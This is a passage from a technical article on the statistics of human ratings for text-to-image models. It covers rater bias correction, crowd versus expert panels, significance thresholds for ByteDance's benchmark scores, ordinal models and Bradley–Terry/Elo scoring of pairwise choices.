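Here $u_{ij}$ is the mark that rater $i$ gives image $j$, and $\psi_j$ is the image's true quality. The bias $\Delta_i$ is positive for a generous rater and negative for a harsh one. $X$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $v_i$ is the rater's inconsistency, which determines how much the noise affects the mark.

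The next table shows a made-up example in which three experts mark four images for structural accuracy.

| Image | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Cat | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Street | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Kitchen | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Average distance from the image's average | +1 | 0 | −1 | |

Ana is a point more generous than the panel as a whole, and Chloe is a point harsher. Correcting for this doesn't change the averages of these four images, because all three experts marked every image and the two biases cancel out. The correction matters when different people mark different images. Suppose Ana and Ben give a garden scene a 4 and a 3, while Ben and Chloe each give a beach scene a 3. The plain averages are 3.5 for the garden and 3 for the beach. With the biases removed, Ana's 4 becomes a 3 and Chloe's 3 becomes a 4, so the garden scores 3 and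 the beach 3.5, which reverses their order.

The full method also gives more weight to consistent raters. After the computer has subtracted the estimated quality and bias from each mark, it calculates the standard deviation of what is left, which is that rater's inconsistency. It then calculates the quality of each image again as a weighted average:

$$\psi_j = \frac{\sum_i v_i^{-2}\,(u_{ij} - \Delta_i)}{\sum_i v_i^{-2}}$$

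It estimates the biases and inconsistencies again from the new scores and repeats these steps until the scores stop changing. In the example, the three experts are equally inconsistent, so the weights make no difference. If one rater had an inconsistency of 0.5 and another of 1, the first rater's marks would count four times as much. If their corrected marks were 4 and 2, the image would score 3.6 instead of 3. A viewer whose marks are random gets a large $v_i$ and hardly affects the result, so nobody has to decide whether to reject the viewer.

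The model fitted the marks better than the older methods on all 22 public datasets that Li, Bampis and colleagues tried. Its scores also stayed closer to the originals when they shuffled some viewers' marks. In *ZREC*, Zhu, Ak and colleagues compared methods on 79 Netflix videos, each rated by 26 people. The average confidence interval was 0.52 points wide with outlier rejection, 0.50 with bias removal, and 0.44 with bias removal and weighting together. When they repeatedly recalculated the scores from a random half of the viewers, the new scores fell within the intervals 56% of the time with outlier rejection, 91% with bias removal, and 89% with bias removal and weighting. On this dataset, bias removal brought most of the improvement in reliability, and weighting mainly narrowed the intervals.

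ITU's standards now include both approaches. The current BT.500 has the rejection rule for ordinary tests and the weighted method for difficult conditions, such as online studies and tests in several laboratories. According to VQEG's *Statistical Analysis Methods (SAM)*, a page about the expert group behind the weighted method, the method is in clause 13.6 of P.910. ITU merged P.910 with two related standards in 2023, but now lists that edition as superseded and has so far released the text of the July 2026 edition only to members. BT.500 is therefore the best public source for the weighted method, and it includes a working program. *In-place Double Stimulus Methodology for Subjective Assessment of High Quality Images* (2025), a study of high-quality pictures, uses the method for online raters.

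### Where the correction fails

The method requires each expert to share images with several colleagues. If the same two experts always worked together, their scores would always be equally far from their average, so the method would rate them as equally inconsistent even if one of them were guessing. ByteDance would therefore have to rotate the pairs.

It also needs enough marks from each person. The 95% confidence interval for a rater's bias is

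$$\Delta_i \pm 1.96\,\frac{v_i}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of marks that person gave. With an inconsistency of 0.8, the margin is 0.05 points for an expert who has marked 900 images and 0.70 for an online worker who has marked five. Correcting the worker's marks by such an uncertain amount could easily make them worse.

VQEG also mentions online raters who use only one or two levels of a five-point scale, a fault that the model doesn't cover. A rater who gives every image a 3 may have no average bias to subtract, but the ratings contain no information about the images. The weighted method will reduce such raters' influence but can't recover the opinions they didn't express. VQEG's experts are considering simpler scales, as well as mid-task checks in which raters have to identify the best and worst items.

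A thoughtful dissenter's ratings can look just like a careless rater's. Suppose one expert has studied ink wash painting and gives high aesthetic marks to sparse images that the others find empty. This expert's marks will often be far from the average, sometimes above it and sometimes below, and the method will treat the difference as noise. This is reasonable for counting fingers, where the majority is usually right, but it makes the aesthetic score partly a measure of what the most conventional raters like. *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements* uses a model that also accounts for content that is hard for everyone to judge. This would help with confusing prompts, but the expert's marks would still be treated as noise because the other raters find the images easy to judge.

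### Crowds instead of experts

Many researchers hire online workers instead of experts. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* (HEIM, 2023) had five different Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rate each sample. They answered multiple-choice questions about alignment, photorealism, aesthetics and originality, and could opt out of any task. HEIM paid 2 cents per answer, based on a wage of $16 an hour, and spent $13,433.55 in total. At that wage, 2 cents covers 4.5 seconds of work. That may be enough time to decide whether a picture is attractive, but workers who have to compare an image with a long prompt need longer, so they earn less than $16 an hour.

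Researchers who used human raters seldom described the process in full. Otani and colleagues reviewed 37 papers for *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, most of them from conferences between 2017 and 2022. Only 20 included human evaluation. Of these, 18 reported how many images people had rated, but only four reported the number of ratings per image, and none reported how well the raters agreed. Most also left out how they selected workers and what they paid them.

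An experiment by Otani and colleagues shows how much selection matters. They published the same task on Mechanical Turk on the same day with four sets of entry requirements. As in their test of question wording, three workers rated the fidelity and alignment of each of 200 images. The task used the more specific questions and labels.

| Who could take part | Alpha, fidelity | Alpha, alignment | Median time | Fidelity, generated images | Fidelity, photographs |
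|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced workers | 0.11 | 0.10 | 12 s | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| The same, in English-speaking countries | 0.39 | 0.26 | 16 s | 2.83 | 4.43 |
| The same, after passing a short test | 0.37 | 0.40 | 20 s | 2.71 | 4.32 |
| Workers with Amazon's "Master" status | 0.53 | 0.44 | 25 s | 2.65 | 4.58 |

The "experienced" workers had completed more than 5,000 tasks with an approval rate of at least 99%, but this was clearly not enough. They worked fastest, agreed least and gave the generated images a fidelity score of 3.81, compared with 2.65 from the Masters. The higher score alone would make Stable Diffusion look quite convincing, whereas the Masters' score is below the middle of the scale. The gap between photographs and generated images was 0.97 points for the experienced workers and 1.93 for the Masters, which suggests that the more careful workers could tell them apart better.

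The short test, which had three simple questions, raised agreement on alignment but not on fidelity, probably because workers have to understand the caption to judge alignment, while anyone can form an opinion on whether a picture looks real. With 200 images and no confidence intervals, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. Stricter requirements also leave fewer workers and make a study slower.

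Crowds can still produce ratings quickly. In the main study by Otani and colleagues, 148 Masters gave 15,000 ratings in 30 hours at 5 cents each, or $750 before any platform fees. The researchers capped each worker at 40 tasks in the pilot and 250 in the main study to keep a few busy workers from dominating the results. The cap makes the panel more varied but leaves fewer ratings for estimating each worker's bias.

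Trained experts are the better choice for structural accuracy because they know where to find faults and have time to look for them. The case for experts is weaker for aesthetic quality, since a company presumably wants to know what its customers like, and a thousand ordinary users represent those customers better than 20 experts do.

### Shared perception or a house standard

Trained experts may agree because they have learned to notice the same faults, such as a sixth finger or a shadow that falls the wrong way, which a beginner may overlook. They may also agree because they have learned the same scoring rules. The image itself doesn't determine whether a sixth finger deserves a 2 or a 3, so ByteDance had to decide, and another company could reasonably decide differently.

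The qualification test encourages both kinds of agreement. Candidates pass by agreeing with the existing experts, so someone who notices more faults than the experts do can fail, as can someone who notices fewer. Rechecks and suspensions then press those who passed to stay close to the standard. High agreement after this process would show that the training worked, but would be weak evidence that the standard is right.

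Bias correction can't settle the question either. If every expert is half a point too harsh, the model fits the marks equally well by assuming that every image is half a point worse. Li, Bampis and colleagues deal with this by requiring the biases to add up to zero. They acknowledge that this assumes the viewers are a random sample of people rather than, for example, all experts, who may all tend to give lower marks. ByteDance's panel doesn't meet that assumption.

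Across the 12 models that Dong and colleagues list, the experts' Elo scores span 205 points and the public's span 100. The researchers conclude that experts are more sensitive to small differences, while ordinary users declare more ties. This is plausible, but people who had learned the same rule for choosing between imperfect images would also favour the same models more consistently, which would widen the spread of scores. Experts also give structural faults much more weight than the public does, perhaps because they notice these faults more easily or because their training taught them to care about them.

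ByteDance could test detection and severity in separate tasks to tell whether training improves raters' perception or teaches them a house standard. To test detection, it could retouch some images to add or remove a fault, then ask people before and after training to point out anything wrong. If they found more real faults after training without reporting more imaginary ones, the training would have improved their perception. To test for a house standard, it could give two teams the same definition of structural accuracy and have each write its own level descriptions, choose its own reference examples and train a separate panel with them. If both panels found the same sixth fingers but one gave them a 2 and the other a 3, the difference would come from the descriptions and examples.

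A company can still use a house standard to check whether its new model draws better hands than the last one, as long as the standard stays the same. Dong and colleagues suggest using differences between the expert and public rankings to recalibrate the experts, so that their scores better reflect what ordinary users want. This could make the scores more relevant, but scores from before and after recalibration would no longer be comparable. The two rankings would also agree partly because ByteDance had adjusted one to match the other. To track the effect of recalibration, the company could include a fixed set of old images in every round, without telling the experts, and check whether the images' scores change.

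## From ratings to a mean, and how large a difference counts

ByteDance reports the average of the 3,016 marks its experts give each model on each criterion. For structural accuracy, the averages were 3.87 for Seedream 3.0 and 3.79 for Imagen 3. Seedream may be better at hands and cups, but the gap of 0.08 could also come from the images the models happened to produce, the prompts ByteDance chose or the experts it hired.

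### From single marks to a model's score

The analyst first averages the two experts' marks for each image, then the four images for each prompt, and finally the prompts. Here is a made-up benchmark with only two prompts, scored for prompt following:

| Prompt | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Prompt average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cats and two pillows | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.0 |
| An orca | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

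The model's score is the average of 4.0 and 1.5, or 2.75. Averaging all eight images at once would give the same result, so the order of the steps matters only when images are missing. If the model fails to produce the last two orcas, the remaining six images average 3.0, which is higher than before because the prompt that the model handles badly counts for less. Averaging within each prompt first gives 2.5.

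Speech researchers also pool ratings in this way. Pinson explains in *The Precision and Repeatability of Media Quality Comparisons* that a speech test averages all the ratings of all the recordings from one system, often with only six or eight listeners per recording. In picture and video tests, each item has its own score, usually from 15 or 24 viewers. ByteDance's use of two experts per image is therefore closer to practice in speech tests than in video tests. But NTIA, the US telecommunications agency where Pinson works, notes that different scenes have a major effect on picture scores, while different talkers and sentences produce similar speech scores. The choice of prompts therefore probably matters more in an image model test than the choice of sentences does in a speech test.

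### Why each prompt gets four images

When Dong and colleagues compared a model with itself, the false alarm rate fell from as much as 30% with one image per prompt to below 5% with four. The 30% is strange, because if an analyst sets the false alarm rate at 5%, it should stay at 5% however many images there are. With fewer images, the test should just require a larger gap.

The paper doesn't describe the test in detail, but a fixed threshold would explain both figures. Suppose that any gap above some value $d$ counts as significant. With one image per prompt, chance gaps exceed $d$ 30% of the time if $d$ is 1.04 standard deviations of the gap. Making four images per prompt halves that standard deviation, so the same $d$ is now 2.07 standard deviations from zero:

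$$P(|Z| > 1.04) \approx 0.30, \qquad P(|Z| > 2.07) \approx 0.04$$

Here $Z$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If this explanation is right, a company that applies a fixed rule of thumb to a cheaper test with one image per prompt will see many differences that aren't there.

### The standard error in a worked example

A model's score has a standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary if the company repeated the test. ByteDance's reports include 95% confidence intervals, but the published table of scores doesn't, so readers have to estimate them. The variance formula in *MEF* is

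$$\mathrm{var}(M) = \frac{1}{n^2 k}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{var}(a_i)$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts, $k$ the number of results for each prompt and $\mathrm{var}(a_i)$ the variance of the results for prompt $i$. An average of $k$ independent results has a variance of $\mathrm{var}(a_i)/k$. Adding these up over the prompts and dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the overall average.

In the example above, the variances are 0.67 for the cats and 0.33 for the orcas, so $\mathrm{var}(M)$ is $1/(2^2 \times 4)$, or 0.0625, and the standard error is 0.25. The large difference between the two prompt averages doesn't enter the calculation.

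For the full benchmark, assume a variance of 0.6 within each prompt. This would be the case if the true quality of images from the same prompt had a variance of 0.28 and each expert's mark had a random error of 0.8 points. The error has a variance of 0.64, which averaging two experts reduces to 0.32. With 377 prompts and four images each,

$$\mathrm{SE}(M) = \sqrt{\frac{0.6}{377 \times 4}} \approx 0.020$$

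Two models each have an error of this size, so the standard error of the gap between them is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 0.028. A gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors:

$$1.96 \times 0.028 \approx 0.055$$

At the stricter 1% level, which ByteDance uses, the gap has to be about 0.073.

Two experts mark each of the four images, so their marks for each image are averaged first and $k$ is 4. Setting $k$ to 8 would make the standard error more than a tenth too small, because both marks for an image reflect the same missing pillow and so aren't independent.

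Dong and colleagues use 0.1 as a rule of thumb for a significant gap, nearly twice the 0.055 in the example. This may be partly because ratings are noisier in some comparisons than in others, and a general rule has to cover the noisier ones too. Pinson similarly defines a threshold for single items as the smallest gap at which 95% of pairs test as significantly different. A cautious rule also makes sense because a true gap of 0.055 would reach significance only about half the time, compared with about 94% of the time for a true gap of 0.1.

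The next table applies both thresholds to some of ByteDance's published scores.

| Criterion | Models | Gap | Above 0.055 | Above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic quality | Seedream 3.0 and Midjourney V6.1 | 0.01 | No | No |
| Prompt following | Imagen 3 and Ideogram 3.0 | 0.05 | No | No |
| Structural accuracy | Seedream 3.0 and Imagen 3 | 0.08 | Yes | No |
| Prompt following | Flux 1.1 [pro] and Midjourney V6.1 | 0.12 | Yes | Yes |
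| Aesthetic quality | Seedream 3.0 and GPT-4o | 0.22 | Yes | Yes |

Whether Seedream's lead over Imagen on structural accuracy counts as a difference depends on the threshold, and the lead is unproven unless the real variance is known. On aesthetic quality, the six models form two groups. Seedream and Midjourney are level at the top, and no gap among the other four exceeds 0.1, so their order means little.

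Six models make 15 pairs on each of the three criteria, or 45 in all. If all the models were equally good, tests at the 5% level would still produce about two significant differences per evaluation, and tests at the 1% level would produce about one in every two evaluations. This is another reason to prefer a threshold above 0.055.

### Other prompts and other experts

The traditional formula divides the variance of the items by their number, which assumes the items are a random sample. Dong and colleagues reject it because people wrote and selected ByteDance's prompts by hand to cover particular abilities and uses. Their formula treats the 377 prompts as fixed and counts only the variation within each prompt, so it estimates how much the score would change if the same models produced new images for the same prompts.

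This is the right calculation for a team that wants to know whether its new model beats the old one on this benchmark. How the models would compare on other prompts is more uncertain, even though ByteDance didn't draw its prompts at random.

The comparison between Flux 1.1 and Midjourney V6.1 depends on the mix of prompts. Flux leads on prompt following by 0.12 overall and by 0.28 on film prompts, but Midjourney leads by 0.21 on art prompts. Art prompts make up 21% of the benchmark. If they made up half, and the other uses kept their relative proportions, the two models would be level. An illustrator and a film-maker could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same test, and making more images for each prompt wouldn't change that.

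The formula also omits most of the uncertainty about the experts. It accounts for random errors in their marks, but not for a preference for one model's style. Side-by-side marking and bias correction don't remove that preference.

Rough numbers show how large these effects could be. Suppose one model's true advantage over another varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Suppose also that 20 experts share the work equally, and the advantage they see varies from expert to expert with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Both standard deviations are guesses.

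| What could have been different | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| The images | 0.028 | 0.055 |
| The images and the prompts | 0.050 | 0.098 |
| The images and the experts | 0.053 | 0.104 |
| The images, the prompts and the experts | 0.067 | 0.131 |

Under these assumptions, the 0.1 rule is about right if a result needs to hold for either new prompts of the same kind or new experts with similar training, but a little too lenient if it needs to hold for both. The rule might still be wrong for other kinds of prompts or raters, as the art prompts show.

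If the company used 1,508 prompts with one image each, instead of four images per prompt, it would have the same number of images to mark. The formula would give about the same standard error, if the company already knew the variance within prompts, but the gap needed for new images and prompts would fall from 0.098 to 0.068. However, good prompts take time to write, and nobody can estimate the variation within a prompt from a single image. Four images per prompt is a reasonable compromise for a benchmark of carefully written prompts, though someone with a large supply of real users' prompts might do better with fewer images for each.

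### A measurable gap and a visible one

An experiment with ordinary photographs produced a much larger threshold. Ninety-one people in laboratories in Belgium, the United Kingdom and the United States looked at 210 pairs of photographs and chose the one with the better quality. Each pair showed the same scene through two different cameras. Online raters had already scored the photographs from 1 to 5. The researchers then fitted a curve to the choices,

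$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1\delta)}}$$

where $\delta$ is the gap between the two scores, $p$ is the probability that a viewer chooses the photograph with the higher score, and the computer estimates $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ from the data. The curve reached 75% at a gap of about 0.46. The figure for the individual laboratories ranged from 0.44 to 0.51. If half of the viewers see which photograph is better and the rest guess, 75% will choose correctly, so 0.46 is roughly the gap that half of the viewers can see.

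The 0.46 threshold is compatible with the 0.1 rule because they apply to different comparisons. Developers can use the 0.1 rule to judge whether a gap between two models' averages, each based on 1,508 images, is probably more than chance. The 0.46 threshold applies to one viewer looking at two pictures, so a gap can easily exceed 0.1 and still fall short of 0.46.

Suppose one model is better than another by 0.1 points on every prompt, and the true quality of images from the same prompt has a variance of 0.28, as before. If someone makes one image with each model, the better model produces the better image only about 55% of the time. A user who tries both models once learns almost nothing about which is better, but a company whose customers make millions of images may still care about the difference.

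In ByteDance's table, 34 of the 45 gaps between models exceed 0.1, but only 14 exceed the photographic threshold, and none of those 14 is in aesthetic quality. The comparison is rough because raters scored the photographs for overall quality, and a missing pillow may be easier to see than a slight loss of sharpness.

The 0.46 is also an average over very different pairs. In one pair with a gap of only 0.31, 89 of the 91 people chose the photograph with the higher score, because the other had obvious problems with colour and focus. In another pair, with a gap of 0.60, only 21% chose the higher-scoring photograph. The researchers suspect that the online raters had overrated a photograph whose white areas looked pink. The smallest gap in the experiment was 0.25, so the curve provides little evidence about gaps near 0.1.

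The reverse can happen too, where people see a difference that a test fails to detect. Zhu, Amirpour and colleagues (2026), in *Is there a relationship between Mean Opinion Score (MOS) and Just Noticeable Difference (JND)?*, used video clips at a level of compression where a quarter of viewers can tell a clip from the original. On their scale, a 5 meant that any damage was imperceptible and a 4 that it was perceptible but not annoying. The expected score was therefore

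$$0.75 \times 5 + 0.25 \times 4 = 4.75$$

and the actual average was 4.79. Yet with only 20 viewers, the difference from the original was significant for just 10.71% of the clips. A small panel can miss a difference of 0.2 that some people see, and a large benchmark can detect a difference of 0.1 that hardly anyone would notice in a single pair. Statistical significance depends on the number of marks as well as on the pictures.

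### Ranks or distances?

So far, the calculations have treated marks as ordinary numbers, but the levels raters choose between only have an order. A 4 is better than a 3, and a 3 is better than a 2, though the two steps may not be the same size. On the standard scale, people may see a wider gap between "good" and "fair" than between "excellent" and "good". Dong and colleagues themselves note that going from 1 to 2 differs from going from 4 to 5.

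The spacing matters when two models have differently shaped distributions. Here are two invented ones for structural accuracy:

| | Images with 1 | Images with 2 | Images with 3 | Images with 4 | Images with 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0% | 3.4 |
| Model B | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 3.4 |

Model A usually makes a sound picture, which scores 4, but ruins one in five, which score 1. Model B usually makes a noticeable mistake, which scores 3, but one in five of its images is perfect and scores 5. Their means tie because averaging treats every one-point step as worth the same. Someone who can publish anything that scores 4 or more will much prefer A. A designer who makes four images and keeps the best might prefer B, because the chance of at least one perfect image in four is 59%.

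Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, argue that researchers shouldn't analyse ordered ratings as if the levels were evenly spaced numbers. They looked at articles mentioning Likert scales (ordered scales like this one) in three psychology journals, and every article that analysed such data treated the levels as numbers. They show that this can lead researchers to find effects that don't exist, miss real ones and even put two groups in the wrong order. Averaging several ratings doesn't solve the problem, and there is no sure way to detect it from the ordinary analysis.

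They propose the ordered-probit model instead. It assumes that each image has an underlying quality on a continuous scale, and that a rater gives a higher mark each time the quality passes another threshold. If the underlying quality is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of mark $m$ is

$$P(m) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_m - \mu}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_{m-1} - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

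where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\tau_{m-1}$ and $\tau_m$ are the thresholds on either side of the mark, with $\tau_0 = -\infty$ and $\tau_5 = \infty$. The computer estimates the thresholds from the marks, so the levels don't have to be evenly spaced. It then compares the models' values of $\mu$ instead of their average marks.

The two methods can disagree even when the levels are evenly spaced. In the next example, the thresholds are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Model C has a mean quality of 4.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and Model D has a mean of 4.6 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The percentages are rounded.

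| | Images with 1 | Images with 2 | Images with 3 | Images with 4 | Images with 5 | Average mark | Underlying mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0% | 0% | 5% | 60% | 34% | 4.29 | 4.3 |
| Model D | 2% | 6% | 15% | 24% | 53% | 4.19 | 4.6 |

C has the higher average mark, but D has the higher underlying mean. D's best images are far above the last threshold but still get only the top mark, while its bad images lower its average by the full amount. This could become a bigger problem as models improve and more images reach the top of the scale. GPT-4o already averaged 4.52 for prompt following.

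Whether D is better depends on whether some images rated 5 can be better than others. For aesthetic quality they probably can, since one excellent picture can be much more beautiful than another. For structural accuracy, a 5 might mean that everything is complete and well formed, and it is hard to see how a hand could be better than that. D's advantage would then come from the assumed normal curve, not from the images. The ordered-probit model replaces a questionable assumption about spacing with another about the distribution of quality.

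Averages are also practical to compare because, with hundreds of prompts, they are close to normally distributed even though the individual marks aren't. The usual tests therefore give reasonably accurate error rates for a difference between averages. This doesn't fully answer Liddell and Kruschke, who doubt that the average measures the right thing. But a company that wrote its level descriptions to make the steps between levels roughly equal can defend its average as a summary of those levels.

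In many comparisons, the spacing between rating levels can't change which model has the higher average. A model is certain to have the higher average if its share of images is at least as large as the other model's at 2 or above, at 3 or above, at 4 or above, and at 5, and larger in at least one of these. Models C and D don't meet this condition, because C has more images at 4 or above (94% to 77%) and D has more at 5. Readers can't check it for ByteDance's models, because the paper's results tables give only averages and not these four percentages for each model and criterion.

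Where the distributions do cross, an analyst can fit an ordinal model and see whether the ranking changes. *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology* explains how to do this in the statistical software R. It covers three classes of model, including the cumulative models, which include the ordered probit. If the ordinary average and the ordinal model give the same ranking, the company can publish the average, which is much easier to explain. If they don't, it should publish the distributions.

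### Scores from other tests and other years

*Mean opinion score interpretation and reporting* (ITU Recommendation P.800.2, 2016, still in force) advises against directly comparing scores from separate experiments unless researchers designed the experiments for that purpose. Even then, they should check statistically that the comparison is valid.

One reason is the range effect that BT.500 warns about, in which raters spread their marks over the whole scale. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) studied this effect in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, using a series of listening tests that gradually narrowed to a few of the better systems. If a system's score changes as the weaker ones drop out, a likely cause is the change in the other recordings raters hear.

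In the most extreme case, raters would give the worst image in a test a 1 and the best a 5, and spread the others evenly between them. An image with true quality $q$ on a scale of 0 to 100 would then get the mark

$$1 + 4\,\frac{q - q_{\min}}{q_{\max} - q_{\min}}$$

where $q_{\min}$ and $q_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest quality in the test. An image with a quality of 70 would get a 4 among images that range from 40 to 80, and a 2 among images that range from 60 to 100. Real raters don't stretch their marks this far, especially if they have written descriptions of each level.

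The range of image quality in a test also affects the gaps between scores. Images with qualities of 70 and 75 would be 0.5 points apart in a test that ranged from 40 to 80, but 1.33 points apart in one that ranged from 65 to 80. The 0.1 rule therefore doesn't automatically apply to another benchmark, even one with the same number of prompts and images.

Rankings are more consistent between laboratories than scores. Pinson compared laboratories that had tested the same material and counted how often both found a significant difference between two items but disagreed about which was better. In equivalent tests, this should happen for less than 0.31% of pairs. She takes a rate above 1% as a sign that the laboratories differed in their method, conditions or viewers. These figures apply only to tests of the same items, and two image benchmarks usually use different prompts and compare different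 models.

Old scores also become harder to interpret as models improve. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ELIQ* that the same score can represent quite different levels of quality in different generations of models. Faults that used to be obvious become rarer, new ones appear, and raters' expectations change with them. A portrait that was rated 5 for aesthetic quality in 2023 might be rated 3 beside today's images. Ratings of structural accuracy should change less, since a hand should always have five fingers, but a description such as "a fault that most viewers would notice" still depends on what viewers are used to.

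This is plausible, but their experiments don't measure the drift, which would require a new panel to rate old images again. Instead, they test a program that learns from pairs of better and worse images, without any human scores. The better images come from recent models. The worse ones are made by adding noise, using older models or matching images with the wrong prompts. Developers can make new pairs when better models arrive, which is far cheaper than collecting new ratings. EvalMi-50K, one of the datasets that Li and colleagues list, has more than 2.4 million ratings.

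They then check the program against human scores from 2023 and 2024, the kind of labels they consider unreliable for newer models. A correlation within one old dataset can remain valid even when the scale has drifted, because it depends only on how the scores relate to each other. But the results can't show how well the program judges the newest images. If developers retrain it with better examples, its new scores may not be comparable with its old ones.

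To combine human scores from different tests, researchers need some images in common. *Cuid* (2020), a study of photographic quality, warns against pooling scores from sessions with different images and different people without an experiment to realign the scales. In the simplest such experiment, one panel rates a selection of images from both tests. Suppose that two images scored 2.0 and 4.0 in the old test and now score 1.5 and 3.0. A straight line through these points multiplies each old score by 0.75, so an old 3.6 becomes a 2.7. In practice, researchers would need many more than two images, spread over the whole range of quality, and would have to check that a straight line fits. They would also need a separate line for each criterion, because raters' standards may have shifted for beauty but not for hands.

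## Absolute ratings compared with pairwise choices

Ratings are hard to compare largely because every panel and every rater uses the scale a little differently. A rater who only has to choose the portrait with the better hands doesn't need to decide whether a sixth finger deserves a 2 or a 3. But an analyst still has to turn the choices into scores, and those scores can show which of two models draws better hands, but not whether either draws them well.

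### From choices to scores

The usual way to do this is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each image or model a strength $s$. The probability that a rater prefers $i$ to $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q_i - q_j)}}, \qquad q_i = \ln s_i$$

so a model that is three times as strong as another should win three comparisons out of four. An Elo score is the same quantity on the scale that chess players use:

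$$R_i = 1500 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,q_i, \qquad P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

The 1500 is arbitrary, and only the gaps between scores matter.

| Elo gap | How often the higher-scoring model wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 35 | 55% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 191 | 75% |
| 400 | 91% |

If ByteDance uses this scale, the 205-point gap between the first and last models in its expert ranking means that experts would prefer the first to the last about 76% of the time.

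Suppose that raters compare three models, 20 times for each pair:

| Comparison | Result | Fitted win rate | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 15 to 5 | 70% | 14 |
| B against C | 15 to 5 | 70% | 14 |
| A against C | 16 to 4 | 85% | 17 |

The first two results alone would make A three times as strong as B, and B three times as strong as C. A should then beat C nine times out of ten, or 18 times in 20, but it won only 16. No set of scores fits all three results exactly, so the computer finds the scores that make the combined results most likely. These are 1649 for A, 1500 for B and 1351 for C. With these scores, each model's expected wins equal its actual wins (31 for A, 20 for B and 9 for C).

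In chess, scores instead change after every game:

$$R_i \leftarrow R_i + K(o - E)$$

Here $o$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, $E$ is the win probability calculated from the old scores, and $K$ sets the step size. If $K$ is 32, beating an equal opponent earns 16 points, and beating one rated 400 points lower earns about 3. The final scores depend slightly on the order of the comparisons, so an analyst who already has all the results can go through them many times or fit the Bradley–Terry model directly.

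*A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) provides free software that uses Thurstone's model, calculates confidence intervals and checks for outlying raters. Thurstone's model assumes normally distributed errors and gives results very similar to those of the Bradley–Terry model. If a certain gap between two images' scores means the higher-scoring image has a 75% chance of being chosen, twice that gap means a 90% chance in the Bradley–Terry model and 91% in Thurstone's.

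Ties need a rule of their own. The simplest is to count a tie as half a win for each side, but then 20 ties look the same as ten wins each. In the first case nobody saw a difference, and in the second everyone saw one but they disagreed about which model was better. Davidson's extension of the Bradley–Terry model keeps the two cases apart by giving ties their own probability:

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{s_i s_j}}{s_i + s_j + \nu\sqrt{s_i s_j}}$$

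The parameter $\nu$, estimated from the data, measures how readily raters declare a tie. If $\nu$ is 1, two equally strong models tie a third of the time, and a model nine times as strong as its opponent wins 69% of the time, ties 23% and loses 8%.

### What each method leaves out

Pairwise choices contain no information about the models' overall quality, because adding 100 points to every Elo score changes none of the predicted results. If three models all draw cats with five legs, raters can still choose the least bad cat every time, and the ranking will look just like a ranking of three excellent models. ByteDance's answer options "both good" and "both bad" provide some information about overall quality, but counting both as ties discards it.

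An absolute rating shows how good an image is, but it also depends on how generous or harsh the rater is. When one person compares two images, this bias affects both equally and cancels out. Bias correction can do much the same for absolute ratings, but it can't remove the limits of the scale. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) describes the limit at the top of the scale, where two images can both get the highest rating even if one is significantly better. In a comparison, the rater would choose the better one.

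Images that differ slightly in quality can get the same rating at any level of the scale. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) studies the simplest case, in which each rater gives an image a 1 if its quality is above a personal threshold and a 0 otherwise. Suppose two portraits have qualities of 0.60 and 0.62, and raters' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only 2% of raters would have a threshold between those two values, so it would take an average of 50 raters to find one who gives the portraits different marks, whereas a single direct comparison would settle their order.

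If everyone agrees on the true order and never makes a mistake, the number of raters needed for a nearly perfect ranking of $n$ items from absolute ratings provably grows with $n^2$, whereas the number of choices needed for a ranking from pairwise comparisons grows with only $n \log n$. Under these assumptions, the whole difference comes from the coarse rating scale.

If ByteDance succeeds in teaching all its experts the same thresholds, two portraits that both deserve a 3 will get a 3 from everyone, and adding experts won't separate them. Random variation in the marks helps a little, because the better portrait will get a 4 slightly more often. The problem is much smaller when comparing whole models, because even a slight difference in quality moves some of their 1,508 images across a threshold.

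### The same experts using both methods

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same people judge the same pictures by absolute rating and by pairwise choice. Their dataset, PPAINT, contains Chinese paintings rather than generated images, so there were no prompts to follow. Fifteen specialists from fine-arts academies judged 150 paintings. Each of the three categories (flower-and-bird, landscape and figure painting) had 50 paintings and five specialists. The criteria were brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception (roughly, the mood a painting conveys) and overall quality.

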